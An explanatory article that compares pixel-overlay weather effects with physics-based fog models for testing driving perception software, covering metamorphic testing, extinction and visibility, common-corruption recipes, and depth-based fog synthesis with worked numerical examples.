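# Fog and Rain Overlays Versus Physics-Based Weather Models in Testing Machine Perception

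## Light in bad weather, sensors, and tests that compare two outputs

Automated vehicles use perception software to locate pedestrians, cars and lanes in data from cameras, radars and lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses). Fog, rain and snow degrade these data. Labelled recordings of bad weather are scarce, so engineers often add the weather to clear-weather recordings. Suppose a photograph shows a street with a pedestrian 50 metres ahead. The detector, the part of the software that draws a box around each object it recognises, marks the pedestrian. An engineer then whitens the photograph until it looks foggy and runs the detector again, and it no longer draws a box around the pedestrian.

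The detector missed the pedestrian in the filtered image, and it might have done the same in real fog. But real fog whitens distant objects more than near ones, while the engineer's filter whitened everything equally, so the pedestrian might have stayed clear enough to detect in real fog. Such a filter is a *pixel overlay*, which changes image values without using the distances in the scene or a model of the sensor. A *physics-based model* computes how particles weaken and scatter light over those distances and, in fuller versions, how the sensor responds to the light that arrives.

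### Testing without a known right answer

Testers normally compare a program's output with the right answer, which is supplied by a test oracle. For perception, nobody has written down a rule that supplies it. The input is a grid of pixel values, which *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out is poorly suited to formal specification languages. A logical statement about pedestrians needs a symbol for "pedestrian", and the pixels contain none. Engineers use examples instead. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), they specify what a pedestrian is through the pictures of pedestrians in a training set. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) treats such data as an implicit specification that lacks mathematical precision. Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023)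 interviewed people in the industry for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* and found that practitioners had difficulty stating requirements upfront and often resorted to driving scenarios and descriptions of the intended operating conditions.

Labeling images by hand takes money and time, and every new weather condition calls for new images. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed a cheaper check. They start from a test that the program seems to have passed and derive a second test whose result must be consistent with the first result. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. The answer is hard to verify in a large network, but if the links run both ways, it is easy to check that the shortest path from B to A is as long as the one from A to B.

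A *metamorphic relation* is the rule that connects the two runs. It specifies how a system's output may change when its input changes in a known way. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) calls the two inputs the source and the follow-up, and stresses that the method is efficient because one relation can be used for any number of automatically generated pairs.

The sine function gives a simple example. For every x, sin(−x) = −sin(x). A tester who doesn't know sin(0.73) can run a program on 0.73, get 0.6669, then run it on −0.73 and expect −0.6669. If the second result differs by more than rounding error, at least one of the two answers is wrong. A match doesn't prove that either answer is right, because a program that returned x would also satisfy the relation for every input.

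*DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) applies this kind of test to driving. Its relation is that software steering from camera images should choose about the same steering angle for the same road in fine weather and in rain. Since a small change of angle is harmless, a violation counts only when the two angles differ by more than a set bound. The testing tool DeepTest (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) uses a similar rule for changed lighting. For the street photograph, the relation would be that a detector which reports a pedestrian in the clear image still reports that pedestrian after the engineer adds light fog. A detector that misses the pedestrian in both images passes, as the broken sine program does.

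Unlike the sine relation, which is a theorem, the rule that a detector should still report a pedestrian in fog is a judgement, and it becomes false once the fog is thick enough to hide the pedestrian. A missing box may therefore mean that the detector is faulty, that no real fog could produce the image, or that the pedestrian really is invisible. Zhang and colleagues raised the second possibility against DeepTest, which simulates rain by drawing lines over the picture. They argued that such images make it difficult to tell whether the driving model or the test failed. Tests of language software have the same difficulty, because a small edit to a sentence can change its meaning. Terragni's group examined 937 violations by hand and found that about 62 percent were real faults.

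### What fog does to light

Fog consists of water droplets suspended in the air near the ground. A droplet in the path of a beam can absorb light, turning it into heat, or scatter it in another direction. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), in *Measurement of Visibility*, attributes the loss of visibility mainly to scattering. The difference hardly matters for light travelling from a pedestrian to a camera, because either process removes it from the beam.

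The *extinction coefficient* β measures how fast a beam loses light to the two processes together, per metre of path. Over a very short step dx, the beam loses the share β dx of the light F that remains in it:

dF = −βF dx

Uniform fog removes the same fraction of the remaining light in each step of equal length, so the light decreases exponentially with distance. After a distance d, the fraction that remains is the *transmission*, exp(−βd). This law strictly holds only for a single wavelength, but the WMO accepts it as a good approximation for ordinary light.

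*Visibility*, in the technical sense of meteorological optical range, is the distance V at which transmission falls to 5 percent. Setting exp(−βV) = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

V = −ln(0.05)/β ≈ 3/β

The 5 percent threshold is a convention. In 1924 the meteorologist Harald Koschmieder showed that the contrast of an object against the horizon shrinks by the same exponential factor, so the threshold depends on the lowest contrast an observer can still see. Koschmieder chose 2 percent. WMO lists other proposals from 0.77 to 20 percent, and aviation settled on 5 because runway markings contrast less with the ground than a dark object does with the sky. At 2 percent the same fog would have a visibility of 3.9/β, nearly a third longer, so visibilities in metres from two works are directly comparable only if both use the same threshold.

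By international definition, as the Glossary of Meteorology gives it, fog reduces visibility below 1 kilometre. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, turn that limit into a minimum extinction coefficient of 0.003 per metre. Road engineers can be stricter: *What happens to a ToF LiDAR in fog?* (2020) cites a French road standard that recognises no fog above 400 metres. Test images straddle these limits. Foggy Cityscapes, a much-used set of street photographs with computed fog, comes in three densities, which Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, list as visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The lightest of them counts as fog for a meteorologist but not under the French standard. The densest fog in FogDrive, Panwar and colleagues' own simulated dataset, has a visibility of 50 metres. The exponential law gives the following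 transmissions:

| Visibility | β (per metre) | Transmission at 25 m | At 50 m | At 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 93% | 86% | 74% |
| 600 m | 0.005 | 88% | 78% | 61% |
| 150 m | 0.02 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

Most of the light travelling from the pedestrian at 50 metres to the sensor therefore gets through the thinner fogs, but almost none gets through the thickest, even though all four rows would be called "foggy".

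Besides blocking some of the light from objects, droplets scatter light from the sun and sky toward the camera. This added light, called *airlight*, increases with distance, so a black object looks brighter the farther away it is, until it matches the horizon behind it. Distant objects disappear in daytime fog more because of airlight than because the scene gets darker.

Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019), in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, measured both parts in a 30-metre fog chamber in Clermont-Ferrand. They moved three boards, reflecting 5, 50 and 90 percent of incoming light, along the camera's line of sight and recorded the intensity on the camera chip. As the fog thickened, the bright board got darker, the dark board got brighter and the middle one stayed about the same. A filter that adds the same brightness to every pixel cannot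 reproduce this. The light in the chamber came from a car's high beams, so the extra brightness on the dark board was scattered headlight rather than skylight, but the loss of contrast followed the same pattern.

A visibility figure for a real road is less certain than the formula suggests. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes sensors that flash a xenon lamp into the air close to the instrument and calculate the extinction coefficient from the light scattered forward. The result applies to a whole street only if the fog is uniform along it.

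### Droplets, drops, flakes and spray

Panwar and colleagues put fog droplets at about 1 to 40 micrometres across. The two fogs in the Clermont-Ferrand chamber had mean diameters of 2 and 6 micrometres, and Bijelic and colleagues found that both reduced contrast similarly. Raindrops are far larger, from about half a millimetre to several millimetres. The water in one 2-millimetre raindrop would make 8 million fog droplets of 10 micrometres, and their combined cross-section in the path of a light beam would be 200 times the raindrop's. This is why fog can close a road even when it holds much less water than rain that leaves the road open.

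Drop size also determines whether a sensor detects a haze or separate objects. Fog droplets are so small and numerous that a model can treat them as a continuous medium with one extinction coefficient. A raindrop near the lens appears as a separate object, and it falls fast enough to blur into a streak during the exposure. The WMO accordingly supports the relation between transmission and visibility in fog but advises more caution with rain and snow, so a rain model that borrows 3/V from fog is less well supported.

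Snowflakes are often larger still, and they are white and fall slowly. In the road experiments of *All Weather Perception* (2016), a single flake could reflect several lidar beams. Road spray, the water that tyres throw up from a wet surface, also caused false detections in these experiments. Spray hangs in clumps behind a moving vehicle. The software grouped lidar echoes from the spray into clusters the size of a person or a car, then tracked these clusters as objects following the vehicle. A *ghost object* is an object that a detector reports where only spray, fog or snow reflected the laser.

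### How a camera and a lidar record a scene

A camera's lens focuses light from the scene onto a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell adds up the light that reaches it during the exposure, and the camera's electronics convert the totals into pixel values, adjusting brightness and colour. When a cell receives both light from the pedestrian and airlight from the fog in between, it records only their sum, so the two cannot be separated from that value alone. An ordinary camera also does not record distance, so computing fog for a photograph requires a *depth map*, a second image that stores the distance to the surface seen at each pixel.

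A lidar sends out a short laser pulse, usually in the near infrared at 905 or 1,550 nanometres, and times the echo. The pulse travels out and back, so the distance is the speed of light times the delay, divided by two. An echo from the pedestrian at 50 metres arrives after about 333 nanoseconds, and an error of one nanosecond shifts the measured position by 15 centimetres. The sensor sweeps many beams across the scene to build a point cloud, a set of positions in space, each with the strength of its echo. Dreissig, Scheuble and colleagues (2023) explain in *Survey on LiDAR Perception in Adverse Weather Conditions* that in bad weather some pulses come back too early because particles reflect them, and others never come back. The light that particles return toward the sensor is called *backscatter*. The pulse also crosses the fog twice. If the extinction coefficient at the laser's wavelength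 (written α) equals the one for visible light, fog with a visibility of 150 metres leaves 14 percent of the echo from 50 metres, while a camera would still receive 37 percent of the pedestrian's light.

### Datasets and scores

Most experiments on weather and perception draw on a few public datasets:

- **Cityscapes** holds street photographs from 50 cities, mostly in Germany, with a class such as road, car or person marked for every pixel. Foggy Cityscapes adds the fog.
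- **KITTI** (2012) combines stereo cameras, a lidar and satellite positioning on one car, in good weather.
- **nuScenes** (2020) has 1,000 driving scenes from six cameras, five radars and a lidar.
- **ACDC** (2021) has 4,006 camera images in fog, rain, snow and darkness, with clear reference views to match. About 1,000 show fog, of no stated density.
- **Seeing Through Fog** (2020) comes from some 10,000 kilometres of driving with cameras, lidar and radar through natural fog and snow.

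Labeled data from real fog is still rare. For their tests on real images, Mohamed and Huang built a fog subset of 1,140 images from Seeing Through Fog. The synthetic training set they made from clear-weather recordings had about 270,000.

Two scores recur. *Average precision* (AP) rates a detector, which draws boxes around objects and gives each box a confidence value. A box counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled box by more than a set amount. Accepting lower-confidence boxes finds more objects but usually lets in more false alarms. AP averages the share of correct boxes over this trade-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, and mAP is the mean AP over classes such as car and pedestrian. *Mean intersection over union* (mIoU) rates software that assigns a class to every pixel. If a car covers 100 pixels and the software marks 80 pixels, 60 of them correctly, the two regions share 60 pixels and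 together cover 120, so the score is 60/120, or 0.5. mIoU is the average of this score over all classes.

Both scores require labels, and synthetic fog images usually reuse those from the clear recording. This saves a lot of labelling work, but the labels can then include cars that thick fog hides from a camera. Panwar and colleagues label vehicles up to 100 metres away and keep the same boxes at every fog density, including one with a visibility of 50 metres. In that fog, 0.2 percent of the light from a car 100 metres away reaches the camera, which is less than one step on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. A camera-only detector still loses points for missing the car.

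## How pixel overlays imitate fog, rain and snow

The simplest overlays apply the same arithmetic to every pixel. DeepTest brightens a road photograph by adding a constant between 10 and 100 to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255, and raises the contrast by multiplying each value by a factor between 1.2 and 3.0. If a pedestrian's jacket has the value 60 and the road behind it 120, adding 50 to both leaves them 60 apart, and multiplying both by 1.5 puts them 90 apart. Fog that lets through 37 percent of the light would shrink the gap to about 22. Tian and colleagues reasonably use these operations to imitate changes in lighting, but brightening an image to imitate fog keeps the contrast that fog would remove.

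### Weather from Photoshop

Tian and colleagues created fog and rain effects by stacking several Adobe Photoshop filters. They cite an online tutorial for each effect, one on misty landscape photographs and one on adding dramatic rain to a picture. A photographer following these tutorials wants a picture that looks like bad weather and doesn't need to know how far away anything in it is.

The test images came from a competition held by Udacity, an online school, and so did the three neural networks under test. Each network looks at the road and outputs a steering angle. DeepTest accepts the angle for a filtered frame if it satisfies this rule:

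(θ_label − θ_changed)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here θ_label is the steering angle that the dataset gives as correct for the frame, θ_changed is the network's angle for the filtered frame, and MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original frames. The tester chooses λ. A small λ flags harmless deviations, and a large one lets dangerous deviations pass. The networks' angles run from −1 to 1, where 1 stands for 25 degrees, and a network called Chauffeur has an MSE of 0.06. On that scale, the rule works out as follows, with violations counted over all three networks:

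| λ | Largest error allowed to Chauffeur | Violations in fog | Violations in rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6° | 9,018 | 6,133 |
| 5 | 14° | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 19° | 2,801 | 63 |

One sentence in the paper swaps the fog and rain counts for λ = 5, but its tables agree on the figures above. Fog appears about one and a half times as troublesome as rain at λ = 1, and about 44 times at λ = 10. We can infer little about real weather from either ratio, because the paper doesn't give a visibility for the fog or a rate in millimetres per hour for the rain. A thinner fog filter or denser rain streaks might have made rain appear more troublesome than fog.

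DeepTest's rule compares a network's output on the changed image with the label, whereas DeepRoad compares it with the network's output on the original image. A network that already steers badly on a clear frame can therefore violate DeepTest's rule in fog even if the fog did not change its output. The allowance also grows with the network's own error, so a worse network gets an easier test. Epoch, with an MSE of 0.10, can be almost 18 degrees off and still pass at λ = 5.

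For simple changes such as rotations, Tian and colleagues discarded settings that raised the average error too much, since the correct steering angle might really have changed. They exempted fog and rain from this screening because the road still bends the same way in bad weather. Without the screening, however, even a filter thick enough to hide the lane markings counts as a fair test. They then inspected the violations by eye to check whether the steering was safe, and judged 34 of those in fog and 23 of those in rain to be false alarms. This check did not cover whether real fog could have produced the pictures. They acknowledged that the pictures may not be exactly reproducible in reality, where the position of the sun and the size and angle of the raindrops vary.

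Retraining Epoch on two-thirds of the filtered frames reduced its error on the remaining foggy frames from 0.18 to 0.10. This result is more encouraging but just as hard to interpret, because Epoch may have become better at steering in fog or only at steering through this particular filter.

### Weather learned from videos

Zhang and colleagues thought DeepTest's fog looked like a dimmed photograph mixed with scrambled smoke. They also objected that streaks drawn over a sharp photograph do not imitate real rain, which wets the camera and blurs the whole picture. Their tool, DeepRoad, learns from videos what bad weather looks like.

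DeepRoad relies on UNIT, a method for translating pictures from one style into another. UNIT trains on two sets of pictures, one of fine weather and one of rain, which need not show the same roads. For each set, an encoder compresses a picture into a list of numbers meant to capture its content, such as the course of the road, and a generator turns such a list back into a picture. Training adjusts other networks to distinguish generated pictures from real ones, and adjusts the generators to produce pictures that those networks classify as real. It also penalizes differences between an original picture and the result of translating it into rain and back, which makes the generators less likely to move the road. After training, DeepRoad encodes a fine-weather frame with the fine-weather encoder and decodes it with the rain generator.

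Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from a YouTube video of a drive in snow and 1,000 from an hour-long relaxation video of rain on a car roof, and removed frames in which the wipers were moving. The translated pictures look more natural than DeepTest's, with softer rain and snow texture on the road, but the evidence for their realism is a visual comparison of examples with YouTube frames. The method uses neither distances nor a model of the sensor, so it is still a pixel overlay, though a learned one. It also gives testers less control, because the snow is as heavy as it was in the video and can't be adjusted. This version of DeepRoad doesn't produce fog, so it can't replace the fog filter that Zhang and colleagues criticised.

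DeepRoad's violation counts varied widely between networks. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, a network called Autumn violated the relation on 5,279 rainy frames and another, Rwightman, on 656. Raising the tolerance to 40 degrees reduced Rwightman's count to zero but left Autumn's unchanged. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn fails because, unlike some other networks, it doesn't use earlier frames.

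Flicker between frames is another possible explanation. Autumn first computes optical flow, the apparent motion of each part of the image from one frame to the next, but DeepRoad translates every frame separately. If the rain texture changes arbitrarily between frames, the optical flow includes motion that never happened. Similarly, 4,112 of DeepTest's 4,448 fog violations at λ = 5 came from a single network, Rambo, whose input consists of the differences among three consecutive frames. Neither group tested this explanation. If it is right, flicker rather than weather caused many of these violations, and making each frame look more natural would not have prevented them.

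### The Common Corruptions recipes

The most widely copied overlays come from image classification, where the task is to name the main object in a photograph. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, also called Common Corruptions. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to test photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by object class. Four of the 15 imitate weather or daylight: fog, snow, frost and brightness. The software library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of the released code, which shows how each works.

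Fog begins with a cloud pattern. The code uses the diamond-square algorithm, which starts from a coarse grid of points and repeatedly fills in the points halfway between them. Each new point gets the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and the offsets shrink as the grid gets finer. This produces large soft patches with smaller wisps inside them. The code rescales the pattern, N, to run from 0 to 1 and combines it with the photograph, whose pixel values also run from 0 (black) to 1 (white):

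new = (old + cN) × m/(m + c)

Here m is the brightest value in the photograph and c sets the severity. If the photograph contains pure white, then m = 1, and writing s for 1/(1 + c) turns the formula into

new = s × old + (1 − s) × N

The output is therefore a mixture of the photograph and the cloud pattern. Real fog also mixes light from the object with airlight, but the object's share is the transmission, exp(−βd), which shrinks with distance. In the overlay, the photograph's share, s, is the same across the whole picture. At the lowest severity it is 0.4, which would be right for an object 10 metres away in fog with a visibility of 33 metres, or 100 metres away in fog with a visibility of 327 metres. The brightness of the overlay's fog does vary across the picture with the cloud pattern, N. Where N is close to 0, the overlay at this severity darkens a white wall to 40 percent of its value,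 while ordinary daytime fog would leave the wall pale.

The snow overlay starts as random noise. The code enlarges the noise so that single dots become blobs, removes every value below a threshold and blurs what remains along a direction within 45 degrees of the vertical. It blends the photograph with a much brighter grey copy of itself, then adds the layer of flakes twice, the second time rotated by 180 degrees. All flakes in a picture are enlarged by the same amount, so none looks nearer to the camera than the others.

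The frost overlay imitates ice crystals on a lens or window. The code picks one of five frost photographs, cuts out a random piece and adds it to the picture with fixed weights. To change brightness, the code converts the colours to hue, saturation and value and adds a constant to the value, which lightens the picture without changing the hue.

For pictures larger than 64 pixels across, the five severities are these (the fog column assumes a photograph that contains pure white):

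| Severity | Fog: contrast kept | Snow: weight of the original picture | Frost: weight of picture and of frost | Brightness added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 80% | 1.00 and 0.40 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 33% | 70% | 0.80 and 0.60 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 29% | 70% | 0.70 and 0.70 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 29% | 65% | 0.65 and 0.70 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 25% | 55% | 0.60 and 0.75 | 0.5 |

The steps between severity levels are uneven. Fog at severities 3 and 4 keeps the same contrast and differs only in how rough the clouds are. The scale also changes with picture size. At severity 1, fog keeps 40 percent of the contrast in a large picture, 71 percent in one 64 pixels wide and 83 percent in one 32 pixels wide or less. Readers therefore have to look up the code to find out how thick the fog was in a test labeled "fog, severity 1".

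The lack of a visibility in metres matters little for Hendrycks and Dietterich's purpose, which was to compare classifiers on identical pictures. They add up a network's errors over the five severities and divide by the errors of AlexNet, an older network, on the same pictures. ResNet-50, a newer network, made 55 percent as many errors as AlexNet on clean photographs and 66 percent as many in fog, so it lost part of its lead. Hendrycks and Dietterich also say that networks should not train on these corruptions before the test. DeepTest's retraining experiment trained on the same filters it used for testing, so its improvement is hard to interpret.

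### The same recipes in driving tests

Driving researchers adopted these effects through software libraries. imgaug, a Python library for altering training and test images, offers the ImageNet-C corruptions at the same five severities through a package derived from Hendrycks and Dietterich's code. It also has its own fog effect, which lays a single layer of dense, gradually varying cloud over the picture. Another of its effects makes a landscape snowy by selecting pixels with a lightness threshold and multiplying their lightness, so grass and a parked car of the same lightness get the same snow. The AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox*, which is general testing software, also uses five severities. It applies rain, fog and snow to test data that a user uploads and calculates the model's accuracy.

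Researchers still use these overlays to test new driving systems. In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested systems that plan a car's path, several of them with vision-language models (AI models that take images and text and answer in text). They altered scenes from nuScenes at three levels: easy, mid and hard. For the camera images, they made fog with imgaug's fog effect at severities 1, 3 and 5 plus grey masks of 10, 30 and 50 percent, snow with imgaug's snow effect at the same severities, and rain with a layer of streaks that gets denser at each level. For the lidar, they used physics-based models, including one called LISA that takes a rainfall or snowfall rate. The camera and lidar weather therefore come from different methods and are matched only by the labels easy, mid and hard.

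The lidar fog takes the values 0.005, 0.02 and 0.06, which Liao and colleagues call the meteorological optical range. These values make sense as extinction coefficients per metre, which correspond to visibilities of 600, 150 and 50 metres. They cannot be visibilities in metres, because the largest would then be only 6 centimetres. In the thickest of these fogs, 55 percent of the light from a car 10 metres away would reach a camera, compared with 0.2 percent from a car 100 metres away. The hard camera overlay leaves at most about 25 percent of the contrast for both cars, even before the grey mask is applied, so it obscures the near car too much and the distant car far too little.

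The study did not apply the same fog to the lidar and the cameras, which affects one of its main comparisons. In fog, the average error of the predicted path rose from 0.43 to 0.62 metres for a version of the system that uses only cameras, and from 0.39 to 0.41 metres for the full version with lidar and radar. Extra sensors plausibly help in fog, but how much they help depends on how thick the fog is for each sensor.

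Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, a group that includes researchers at Mercedes-Benz, put questions about driving scenes to five models. Their fog is a mask M of smoothed noise in four octaves, which means that the mask adds up patterns at four scales, from broad patches to fine wisps. They blend it in with an opacity k between 0.4 and 0.8:

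new = (1 − k) × old + k × 255 × M

Apart from the scale of the pixel values, this formula is the same as ImageNet-C's, and it keeps 20 to 60 percent of the contrast at every distance. With this overlay, four of the five models lost between 1.5 and 2.8 percentage points of accuracy on a set of questions about nuScenes scenes, while DriveFusionQA, a model trained for driving questions, gained 2.4. Artificial glare lowered one model's accuracy by more than 12 points on the same questions. The fog losses may be small because these models cope well with fog, because many questions concern nearby objects that stay recognisable under the mask, or because a model can guess some answers without a clear view. Since the overlay reduces contrast equally for near and distant objects, the scores do not indicate the distance at which a model stops recognising things.

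Mammen and colleagues also sample the opacity separately for each image, even though the nuScenes questions come with several camera views of the same moment. As a result, the front view may show light haze while the view beside it shows fog twice as opaque.

### Guessing the depth

One compromise between a flat overlay and a model based on a depth map is a gradient that thickens the fog from the bottom of the picture toward the horizon, since road surface higher in the picture is usually farther away. This works on an empty, level road. If a camera is 1.5 metres above the road and has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a spot on the road at distance d appears 1,500/d pixels below the horizon. A spot 50 metres ahead is therefore 30 pixels below the horizon, and the gradient can give that row the right amount of fog.

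A pedestrian standing on that spot gets the right amount of fog only at the feet. The waist, 0.9 metres above the ground, is 12 pixels below the horizon, where the gradient assumes a distance of 125 metres. The head is above the horizon and gets as much fog as the sky. The head and shoulders therefore disappear first, which does not happen in real fog. The error would be even worse for a truck close ahead, because most of its rear is above the horizon.

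Another halfway solution uses the correct exponential law with the wrong distances. Some depth estimates only rank surfaces from near to far on a scale from 0 to 1, with no indication of how many metres the scale covers. A fog coefficient of 2 then leaves exp(−2), or 14 percent, of the light from the farthest surface. If that surface is 30 metres away, the fog has a visibility of about 45 metres, and if it is 300 metres away, about 450 metres. The same setting therefore produces dense fog in a narrow street and light fog on a motorway. This method improves on a flat filter because near objects stay clearer than distant ones, but the coefficient is not expressed per metre, so it cannot be converted into a visibility without the true scale.

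### Consistency between images

A fog overlay that looks convincing in a single photograph can still look wrong in a video. If the overlay draws a new noise pattern for every frame, the fog flickers. If it reuses one pattern, the fog patches move with the car, like dirt on the windscreen. Real fog patches don't travel with the car, so they appear to grow and pass to the side as it drives through them, like the rest of the scene.

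Overlays are also difficult to apply to stereo cameras, which calculate distance from how far an object shifts between the left and right images. Nearer objects shift more. If each image gets a different cloud pattern, the matching software finds details in one image that have no match in the other. If both images get the same pattern, the clouds have zero shift, which places them infinitely far away even where they cover a car at 10 metres. The pattern cannot be applied to lidar data at all, because a brightness mask contains no information about when a laser echo should return. Testing a system that combines sensors requires a single description of the fog from which the effect on each sensor can be calculated, which an opacity or severity level does not provide.

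### Where overlays are useful

Overlays need only a photograph, not a depth map, so engineers can apply them to old recordings from a single camera. DeepTest turned 1,000 road images into 70,000 with seven simple changes at ten settings each, and ImageNet-C makes 75 versions of every original picture. Testers can fix the random seed to reproduce the same images after every software update, and they can change one setting while keeping the others the same. Overlays are therefore useful for checking whether a new version of a detector is more sensitive to low contrast than the last one, even if the low contrast doesn't look like fog.

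A tester could tie the severity setting to real fog by raising the overlay's strength until its average contrast matches that of foggy photographs. However, matching the average doesn't ensure that the right parts of the image fade. On a real foggy street, the foreground is clear and the background has disappeared, but a picture with a faded foreground and a clear background can have the same average contrast. The detector that lost the pedestrian at 50 metres depends on the contrast remaining at that range, which an engineer can't calculate without distance data.

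## Fog computed from scene depth

Once every pixel has a distance, an engineer can calculate how much of the pedestrian's contrast is left at 50 metres. The standard formula turns each clear pixel into a foggy one:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

A pixel's value in fog is I = J·t + A(1 − t), where J is its value in the clear photograph and t is the transmission. J·t is what remains of the original picture, and A(1 − t) is the airlight. A is the brightness of fog so deep that nothing shows through it, roughly that of the horizon on a foggy day. If d is the distance in metres to the surface the pixel shows, the pixel's value moves from J toward A as d increases.

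If the visibility is 100 metres, β is about 0.03 per metre. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), let a pedestrian's coat be 0.2, the wall just behind it 0.5, and A 0.8. If both are 10 metres away, t is 0.74, and the formula gives 0.36 for the coat and 0.58 for the wall. The difference between them shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22, which is 74 percent of the original. At 100 metres the values are 0.770 and 0.785, so only 5 percent of the original difference is left, or about four steps on a scale from 0 to 255. An overlay that mixes the photograph with 50 percent white gives 0.60 and 0.75 at either distance.

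| Distance | Contrast left in fog (visibility 100 m) | Contrast left under a 50% white overlay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 74% | 50% |
| 23 m | 50% | 50% |
| 50 m | 22% | 50% |
| 100 m | 5% | 50% |

The two pictures match only at about 23 metres. Under the overlay, a detector may miss a pedestrian at 10 metres whom it would have found in the computed fog. It may also pass the test by finding a car at 100 metres that the computed fog would almost completely hide. The overlay leaves the pedestrian at 50 metres with more than twice as much contrast as the computed fog does.

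Fog can also make a near object easier to see. For example, a pedestrian in a dark coat might stand 10 metres from the camera, in front of an equally dark building at 100 metres. The coat and the building both have the value 0.2 in the clear photograph, so the pedestrian hardly stands out. Computed fog raises the coat to 0.36 and the building to 0.77, which makes the pedestrian a dark figure against a pale background. The white overlay raises both to 0.6, and the pedestrian remains as hard to see as before.

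### What the formula assumes

The formula uses the same β everywhere. Ding, Mota and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images*, found this realistic only over short stretches of road. Suppose β is 0.01 over the first 50 metres and 0.05 over the next 50. An object at 100 metres keeps 5 percent of its contrast, as it would in uniform fog with a β of 0.03. But the pedestrian at 50 metres keeps 61 percent, compared with 22 percent in the uniform fog. If the thicker fog came first, the pedestrian would keep only 8 percent.

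Using a single value of A means assuming that the same ambient light reaches all the fog. In *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017) consider this assumption generally valid only in daytime, because at night street lamps and headlights brighten some parts of the fog more than others. *AutoWeather4D* (2026), which describes a method for changing the weather in driving videos, replaces the single ambient light with a sum over all the light sources in the scene.

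The formula also assumes single scattering, meaning that light from the pedestrian never reaches the camera once a droplet has deflected it. In real fog, some of this light does reach the camera after further deflections, but from a slightly different direction, which blurs the image. The survey *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016) notes that the formula has no term for blur. Path tracing can include it by following light through repeated scattering, but takes far more computation.

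Finally, the formula applies to amounts of light, but the numbers in an image file are not proportional to light. Cameras store pictures on a curve, called gamma correction, that gives more of the scale to dark tones. Suppose a dark coat has a true light value of 0.05, A is 0.8, and half of the light gets through. With a typical curve (an exponent of 2.2), the coat's stored value should be 173 out of 255. Applying the formula directly to the stored values gives 148, which leaves the coat too dark, as if the fog were thinner.

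Ding and colleagues point out that almost all earlier work on removing fog or estimating its density takes this shortcut. To avoid it, they photographed a white sheet at 20 brightness levels and measured the light with a power meter to get the curve of their own camera. Nobody did this for Cityscapes, the source of the best-known foggy images. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) is more cautious. Nobody had calibrated the camera, display or fog brightness independently, so it uses the formula only to motivate its simulator and derives no β from its photographs.

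### Finding the distances

Engineers get the depth map from a pair of cameras, lidar or a neural network. Sakaridis and colleagues used the stereo pairs in Cityscapes to make Foggy Cityscapes. Stereo software finds no match where an object hides a point from one camera, and it often finds a wrong match on blank or shiny surfaces, so the depth maps that come with Cityscapes have large holes and many errors.

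To repair the distance estimates, Sakaridis and colleagues first discarded those whose matched points differed too much in colour. They then divided each photograph into about 2,000 small patches of similar colour and assumed that each patch showed a roughly flat surface. Where at least 60 percent of a patch had usable distances, they fitted a plane through them. They gave each remaining patch the plane of a nearby patch of similar colour. After computing the transmission, they smoothed it with a filter that preserves the edges in the photograph, so that fog behind a car would not spill onto the car.

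The fog formula uses the length of the light's path from a surface to the camera, but a depth map usually stores how far ahead the surface is, measured along the camera's axis. For an object 45 degrees to the side, the path is 41 percent longer than the stored depth. Converting depth to path length is easy to forget, but Sakaridis and colleagues did it before they computed the fog.

Lidar measures distance accurately, but only at scattered points, and it gives no distance for the sky, which returns no echo. Depth-completion software fills the gaps. Mohamed and Huang found that one such model, Marigold-DC, placed the sky only 40 to 50 metres away. In fog with a visibility of 150 metres, a sky at 45 metres would keep 41 percent of its contrast and a car at 100 metres only 14 percent, so the image would show a blue sky above a street that has almost vanished.

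They chose Depth Pro instead, a neural network that estimates distances in metres from a single photograph. On KITTI images, with distances capped at 120 metres, its typical error was 3.9 metres, compared with 1.9 for Marigold-DC, and 81 percent of its estimates were within 25 percent of the lidar measurement, compared with 97 percent for Marigold-DC. But Depth Pro placed the sky 2 to 10 kilometres away, far enough to disappear in any fog, and it needed about 1 second per image instead of 26. The choice makes the whole picture look better but the fog on individual objects less accurate. If Depth Pro misjudges the distance to a pedestrian 50 metres away by 25 percent, the pedestrian keeps 29 or 47 percent of the contrast in this fog instead of 37.

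Viewers notice depth errors most where they change abruptly. *Simulating Photo-realistic Snow and Fog on Existing Images* (von Bernuth, Volk and Bringmann, 2019) reports conspicuous bright or dark spots even where the depth map had only tiny flaws. *Real-World Adverse Weather Image Restoration via Dual-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and Hu, 2025) shows ghosting and uneven fog in several older datasets, including a later version of Foggy Cityscapes, and attributes both to inaccurate depth. Such artifacts give a detector false cues, so an object missed near one is weak evidence of how fog affects detection.

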